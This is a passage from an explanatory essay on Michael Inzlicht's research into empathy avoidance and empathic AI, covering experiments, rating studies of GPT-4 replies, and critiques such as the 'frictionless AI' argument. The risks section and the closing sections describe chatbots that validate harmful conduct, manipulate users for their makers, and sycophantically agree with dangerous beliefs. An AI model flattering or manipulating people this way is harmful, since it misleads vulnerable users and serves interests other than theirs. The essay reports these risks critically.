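This is good evidence that people's beliefs about their own ability affect whether they choose empathy. It is weaker evidence about effort, because the feedback that made people feel more capable of empathy also made them feel less capable at the alternative, and it changed their ratings of effort, unpleasantness and success together. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate effort from the fear of empathizing badly. Their last study comes closer to doing this. Both decks required empathy, one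 for three seconds and the other for ten. People chose the longer time on 38% of trials and rated it as more effortful but no more unpleasant.

The same group has extended the work to compassion, meaning warm concern for someone without necessarily sharing their feelings. Bohn reports in *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* that Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht found people often avoid compassion too when it feels like a lot of effort. In a 2020 paper, *Empathy choice in physicians and non-physicians*, Cameron and Inzlicht found that physicians, who might have had more practice, did not differ reliably from other people in how often they avoided empathy.

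### Empathy outside the laboratory

For *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021) recruited 246 American adults who matched the population on characteristics such as age, sex and income. For a week, an app asked them seven times a day whether they had had an opportunity to empathize in the last 15 minutes. Any exposure to another person's emotions counted as an opportunity, including a friend's sad post on social media.

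Participants reported an opportunity to empathize in 19% of 7,343 surveys, or about nine a day. They reported feeling empathy in 88% of these cases. They empathized most often with people very close to them, and three times as often with positive emotions as with negative ones. They generally reported greater well-being when they empathized.

The 88% probably overestimates how often people respond to emotions they notice. When participants reported no opportunity to empathize, the app later asked whether they had seen anyone's emotions, and about 9% of the time they had. Counting those missed opportunities as failures to empathize lowers the share to roughly 60%. Participants may also have wanted to appear caring.

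The two studies do not contradict each other, although 60% is still well above 35%. Cameron's participants chose whether to empathize with strangers they knew nothing about, while Depow's were mostly responding to friends and family. A partner's good mood is easier to read, and sharing it brings rewards that empathizing with a stranger in a photograph does not. The difference between positive and negative emotions explains less, since Cameron's participants avoided empathizing with happy strangers too. People who avoid a situation altogether, for example by crossing the street to avoid a charity collector, also have no opportunity for empathy to report. Together, the studies support the claim that people tend to avoid empathizing with strangers when they have something easier to do, but not the broader claim that people avoid empathy.

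Cameron and colleagues had seen signs of this themselves. In a supplementary study that described events in short written scenes, people chose empathy more often than detachment and felt more successful at it.

### Is effort the reason?

In *To empathize with a group or an individual*, a Swedish team (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, 2025) ran an independent, preregistered version of the task with 296 Americans, who saw photographs of single people in one block and groups in another. With single people, participants chose empathy 34% of the time, almost exactly the original figure. This match is important given how Inzlicht's earlier findings fared in other laboratories. With groups, however, participants chose empathy 53% of the time, slightly more than chance.

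Moche and colleagues had expected people to avoid empathy for both individuals and groups, so the group result counts against a general aversion to it. But the participants' effort ratings fit Inzlicht's account fairly well. On a five-point scale, they rated empathizing about as effortful for groups (3.46) as for individuals (3.56). They rated describing much harder for groups (3.30) than for individuals (2.74), so describing a group instead of empathizing with it saved little effort. Neither Cameron nor Inzlicht appears to have published a reply, but the 2019 paper had already predicted that people would avoid empathy less when the alternative was also demanding. However, the groups showed a wider range of expressions than the individuals, which may have made their feelings easier to guess.

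Two studies of people with brain damage raise a more direct problem because they test whether people who find empathy effortful tend to avoid it. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026), 24 healthy participants rated the empathy deck as clearly more effortful, but these ratings barely correlated with their choices (−0.09). *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy* (2026) also reports no reliable link between choosing empathy and its perceived effort, unpleasantness or success.

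Small samples could easily miss the link. A study needs about 145 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.23, and the groups in the amygdala study had 20 to 24 each. Still, when participants in the prefrontal study chose whether to share someone's feelings, the correlation with effort was 0.17, and its confidence interval (−0.15 to 0.45) excludes Cameron's estimate. In a second version of the task, about understanding feelings, the correlation was −0.10, and the interval includes that estimate. The evidence that people avoid empathizing with individual strangers is therefore stronger than the evidence that effort is the reason.

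## How he came to write about empathic AI, and what his studies found

If people avoid empathizing with strangers, some strangers go without comfort they need. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It could write a sympathetic message to anyone at any hour, which raised the possibility that a machine could provide that comfort. By September 2023, Inzlicht's laboratory was collecting data on how people judge such messages.

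Inzlicht says he began writing about empathic AI to answer a critic. Anat Perry, a neuroscientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had published *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* that year. She argued that AI is not conscious, so it can produce the words of empathy without the feeling. She also thought that human limits are part of what gives empathy its value. People are often busy, tired or biased, so when someone makes the effort anyway, the recipient feels special. In *The Anti-Anti Approach*, Inzlicht (2024) admits that the title of his reply, "In Praise of Empathic AI", was click-bait. He describes the reply as mostly a defence of AI against criticism that he and his coauthors thought was mistaken. He now considers Perry a friend, and in 2026 they and two coauthors published a review of research on the subject.

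### "In praise of empathic AI"

Inzlicht and Cameron wrote *In praise of empathic AI* with Jason D'Cruz, a philosopher at the University at Albany, and Paul Bloom, a psychologist at Toronto and Yale. It appeared online in December 2023 and in print in February 2024. The four called themselves an unusual group because they had disagreed about what empathy is, how limited it is and whether to be for or against it. Bloom had argued against empathy in *Boston Review*, while Cameron and Inzlicht had treated its limits as partly a matter of choice in their card-deck experiments.

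They agreed on a fairly narrow point. They set aside whether AI can feel anything and asked how its expressions of empathy make the recipient feel. They argued that a message that leaves someone feeling understood and cared for has done some good, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Some of their evidence came from published studies. Ayers and colleagues (2023) had health professionals compare ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on Reddit with those of verified physicians. The professionals preferred the chatbot's answers in 79% of 585 comparisons and rated them more empathetic, although the chatbot's were also much longer. Other researchers had found that people tell virtual agents things they would hide from a person, because they worry less about being judged, and that confiding in a chatbot can feel as good as confiding in a human. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot with about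 two million users at the time, considered it a boyfriend or girlfriend.

Inzlicht and colleagues also named four limits of human empathy that ChatGPT did not seem to share. People avoid empathizing with strangers, and they tire of empathizing over time. They empathize more readily with members of their own ethnic or religious group. They also bend fairness rules to help someone they feel for, whereas ChatGPT cited fairness as a reason not to.

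The claims about people are based on experiments, but those about ChatGPT are based on the authors' informal prompting, which they described in a supplement. They modeled their prompts on classic empathy experiments, but a few researchers trying out one chatbot cannot establish that it is impartial. A chatbot's statement that it values fairness is also weak evidence of how it would treat two people with competing needs. The authors' impression that ChatGPT expressed empathy remarkably well also came from this informal prompting, but the Reddit study supported it.

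The essay also describes dangers, several of which come from the qualities it praises. If AI never tires of listening, people may start to find their friends cold by comparison and end up lonelier. They may leave comforting others to AI and lose the skill, much as drivers who rely on GPS may forget how to get around their own city. Unconditional sympathy could encourage harmful conduct, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit a partner. A trusted chatbot could also manipulate people for the benefit of the company behind it.

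Inzlicht and his colleagues considered it dishonest to deploy empathic AI without telling users what it is. Telling them makes Perry's objection more pressing, because users who know they are talking to a machine also know that it has made no sacrifice for them. The researchers accepted that people might feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort, and called this an open empirical question.

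### Ratings by third-party evaluators

The essay argued that researchers should ask recipients of empathy how they feel. Inzlicht's first experiments instead used third-party evaluators, who rated supportive messages written to someone else. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 556 participants in Canada and the United States.

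The team wrote ten short first-person accounts, five about good experiences and five about bad ones. For each account, participants read one reply by a human and one by GPT-4. They rated how compassionate each reply was on a five-point scale and chose the one that better addressed the situation. In the first two studies, the human replies came from laypeople recruited online. Ten of them wrote replies, and lab members picked the five most compassionate writers. In the last two studies, the human replies came from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. The team used every reply that GPT-4 produced for the studies.

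In the first study, where nobody knew who had written what, the AI replies averaged 4.08 for compassion and the human ones 3.50. In the second and third studies, half of the participants saw labels identifying the author of each reply. The labels reduced the AI's advantage by more than half but did not remove it, as these results from Ovsyannikova and colleagues show:

| Human writers | Labels shown? | AI's lead in compassion (points) | How often participants preferred the AI reply |
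|---|---|---|---|
| Selected laypeople | No | 0.65 | 68% |
| Selected laypeople | Yes | 0.27 | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | No | 0.83 | 74% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 0.38 | 62% |

Participants' preference for the AI shrank once they knew the source of the responses, but they still preferred it. The University of Toronto press article *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* is therefore misleading where it reports that the preference "shifted".

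The fourth study labelled every reply with its source and tested what made the AI's replies seem more compassionate. The AI scored higher than the crisis volunteers on understanding, validation and especially caring (3.24 against 2.69). These qualities explained only part of its lead in compassion. In all four studies, the lead was larger for replies to bad experiences than to good ones.

The AI's overall lead in compassion was highly significant in every study, unlike the borderline results that Schimmack distrusted. The team changed some of its planned statistical tests, but it disclosed this, and the planned analysis of the compassion ratings led to the same conclusion.

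The results are harder to generalise. The raters were judging comfort meant for somebody else, and each exchange was a single written message, with no chance to ask a question or notice a pause. Five volunteers are also too few to represent crisis workers, and they had trained to help callers by telephone. In a supplementary comparison, raters found the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of the selected laypeople, so the word "expert" in the paper's title may be too strong. The studies do show that GPT-4 was better than these ten people at writing short messages that strangers consider compassionate.

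### What recipients feel, and what a label does

Other researchers had already studied how recipients react to AI replies. In 2024, Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation in their own lives and randomly assigned them a reply from a human or an AI. Each reply was labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard by any reply they believed an AI had written. When the labels were accurate, these two effects cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by either.

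Perry and her colleagues tested the effect of the label in nine studies, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025). They gave participants AI-written replies and randomly told them that the author was a human or an AI. People found the same kind of reply more empathetic when they thought a human had written it, but they rated it lower if they suspected that the human had used AI to edit it. This is good evidence for part of Perry's argument, since the quality of the writing cannot explain the difference. It does not show that people value the effort, because they might also doubt that a machine understands them or dislike AI.

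In their 2026 review, Inzlicht, Desmond Ong, Amit Goldenberg and Perry accept both findings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, they call them the "AI advantage" and the "AI penalty".

### The AI empathy choice paradox

These experiments assigned people a source of empathy, but outside the laboratory people can choose their own. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, a plain-language account of Inzlicht's next studies, gives the example of an academic whose paper a journal has just rejected. She is embarrassed to tell her colleagues and doubts that anyone else would understand, so she turns to ChatGPT. How often people would make that choice matters because AI can do little to comfort those who refuse to use it.

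In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) adapted the empathy selection task so that participants chose where to receive empathy from, using decks labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a deck, read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale. Undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the AI ones.

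In the first study, which was exploratory, participants chose the human deck 57% of the time but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher. The team preregistered the other three studies and found the same pattern. In the second, with 196 students, the figures were 58% and just over 0.8 points. The third used replies from the 2025 paper's selected laypeople and crisis volunteers. Against these better writers, the AI's lead fell to about 0.2 points, and participants chose humans 62% of the time.

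The fourth study used real situations instead of imagined ones. Each of 148 participants described six experiences from their own lives, three good and three bad, for which they would appreciate an empathetic reply. For each experience, they chose whether they wanted the reply from a human or an AI, knowing that the researchers would send them replies to two of the six. They chose a human 58% of the time. About half of the participants chose humans for most of their experiences, a quarter chose AI for most, and the rest split their choices evenly.

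The researchers then randomly picked one experience for which the participant had wanted a human and one for which they had wanted an AI. A different online participant wrote each human reply, and GPT-4o wrote the AI ones. Of the original group, 140 people returned to read their labelled replies. Those who received both kinds rated the AI's reply 0.26 points higher for empathy and for making them feel heard.

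Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. They conclude that people avoid empathy from AI but benefit from it when they receive it. The preference for humans seems secure but mild. The benefit is less certain, because participants rated only the replies they had chosen. In the fourth study, participants also decided which of their experiences went to a human and which to an AI. If they saved the things that mattered most for a human, the human writers had the harder job. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the source at random, and found no difference when the labels were accurate. A cautious reading is that a message from an AI, labelled as such, comforts people about as well as one from a stranger, and perhaps slightly better.

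People may also want something from a human that these ratings do not capture. Participants did not reliably feel more connected to the AI than to the better human writers, or find its replies more authentic. None of the studies compared AI with a friend, and none followed people for longer than about a day. Both OpenAI models are now old, so the size of the AI's lead may have changed.

The studies also tested Perry's claim about effort. When participants thought more effort had gone into a reply, they felt more heard, and in two of the studies this link was stronger for human replies, as Perry would expect. Oddly, though, they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as though the AI were a person, or may not have considered that empathy takes it no effort. Participants could also have inferred effort from quality,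 in which case the link is weak evidence that effort itself makes people feel cared for.

### Wisdom of the crowd, and thin empathy

In *Reframing the performance and ethics of empathic AI: Wisdom of the crowd and placebos* (2026), Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, offers a more ordinary explanation for the AI's high scores. He compares AI empathy with the guesses Francis Galton collected at a livestock fair in 1906. Individual guesses of an animal's weight varied widely, but their average was very close to the true weight because the errors cancelled out. A language model learns from the writing of many people consoling one another, so its reply resembles an average with the clumsy parts removed. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that people are getting "a synthesis of human empathy" from AI.

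His explanation fits the third Wenger study, where the AI's lead shrank against better writers, because an average should beat most individuals but not necessarily the best ones. It fits the 2025 results less well, where the AI clearly beat many of the same writers. It does not contradict Inzlicht's main claim, because a message can comfort someone even if the machine that wrote it has only learned what comforting people usually write.

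Molly Crockett goes further, distinguishing "thin" from "thick" empathy. Critics who make this distinction point out that human empathy does more than make someone feel better for a moment. When a friend sits through a difficult conversation, the two become closer, and each can expect help from the other later. A study that ends with a rating of one message cannot measure this. Inzlicht has not shown that AI offers anything comparable, and his essay did not claim that it does. Still, the objection limits what he can conclude from the ratings, because a person might receive many satisfying messages and still have no one to ask for help.

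### His later worries

Inzlicht has voiced a similar worry. Commenting on the 2025 study, he told the University of Toronto that chatbots can provide surface-level compassion but not the deeper care that addresses the root of a mental disorder. He feared that technology companies could gain power over people in need, and that lonely people might withdraw from others and become lonelier. He also expected distrust of empathic AI to fade as people who grew up with it get older, which would make that withdrawal more likely. He said AI could fill gaps but "should never replace the human touch entirely".

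He has less patience with people who reject AI outright. In *What Worries Me About AI and What Doesn’t* (2025), Inzlicht makes fun of a humanities professor who declared AI evil without weighing its benefits and drawbacks. He thinks much scepticism about AI is overblown, though he doesn't believe all the hype either, and he sorts common fears into those to ignore and those to take seriously. One he takes seriously is how chatbots' tendency to please people will affect therapy. He has since helped to study opposition to AI. Some of the findings suggest that certain people's opposition is not really about AI's risks or trade-offs, according to the podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* (Decoding the Gurus, 2026).

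His most developed criticism of AI draws on the effort paradox. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that AI can do harm by making things too easy. They use "friction" to mean the difficulty people meet while pursuing a goal, along with the frustration and corrective feedback that often come with it. In Inzlicht's earlier experiments with Campbell and Wang, adding effort made even pointless tasks feel more meaningful, but too much effort made them feel less so. Zohar and colleagues object to AI but not to washing machines, which also save effort, because AI takes over intellectual and creative work, including the moderate struggle from which people learn.

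They apply the same reasoning to relationships. They think loneliness, like hunger, is unpleasant but pushes people to act, such as by calling an old friend or accepting an invitation they would normally decline. An AI companion could relieve the feeling without fixing its cause. Friends also disagree with people and tell them when they are wrong, while AI companions tend to agree with almost anything, including dangerous beliefs. A month later, *In defense of social friction* (2026), a comment in the journal *Science*, similarly warned that sycophantic AI distorts social judgments and behaviour.

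This is a change of emphasis from the 2023 essay, which treated relief from loneliness mainly as a benefit and habituation as one risk among several. The evidence for the social half of the argument is thin. Zohar and colleagues cite research on loneliness and on sycophantic models, but no study showing that people with AI companions neglect their friends. Participants in Inzlicht's own choice experiments tended to choose humans even though they rated the AI's replies higher, which suggests that easy comfort does not immediately win people over.

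Zohar and colleagues think it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, or to someone whose disability keeps them at home. They worry more about adolescents, who are still learning to make friends and could miss the awkward experiences that teach them how.
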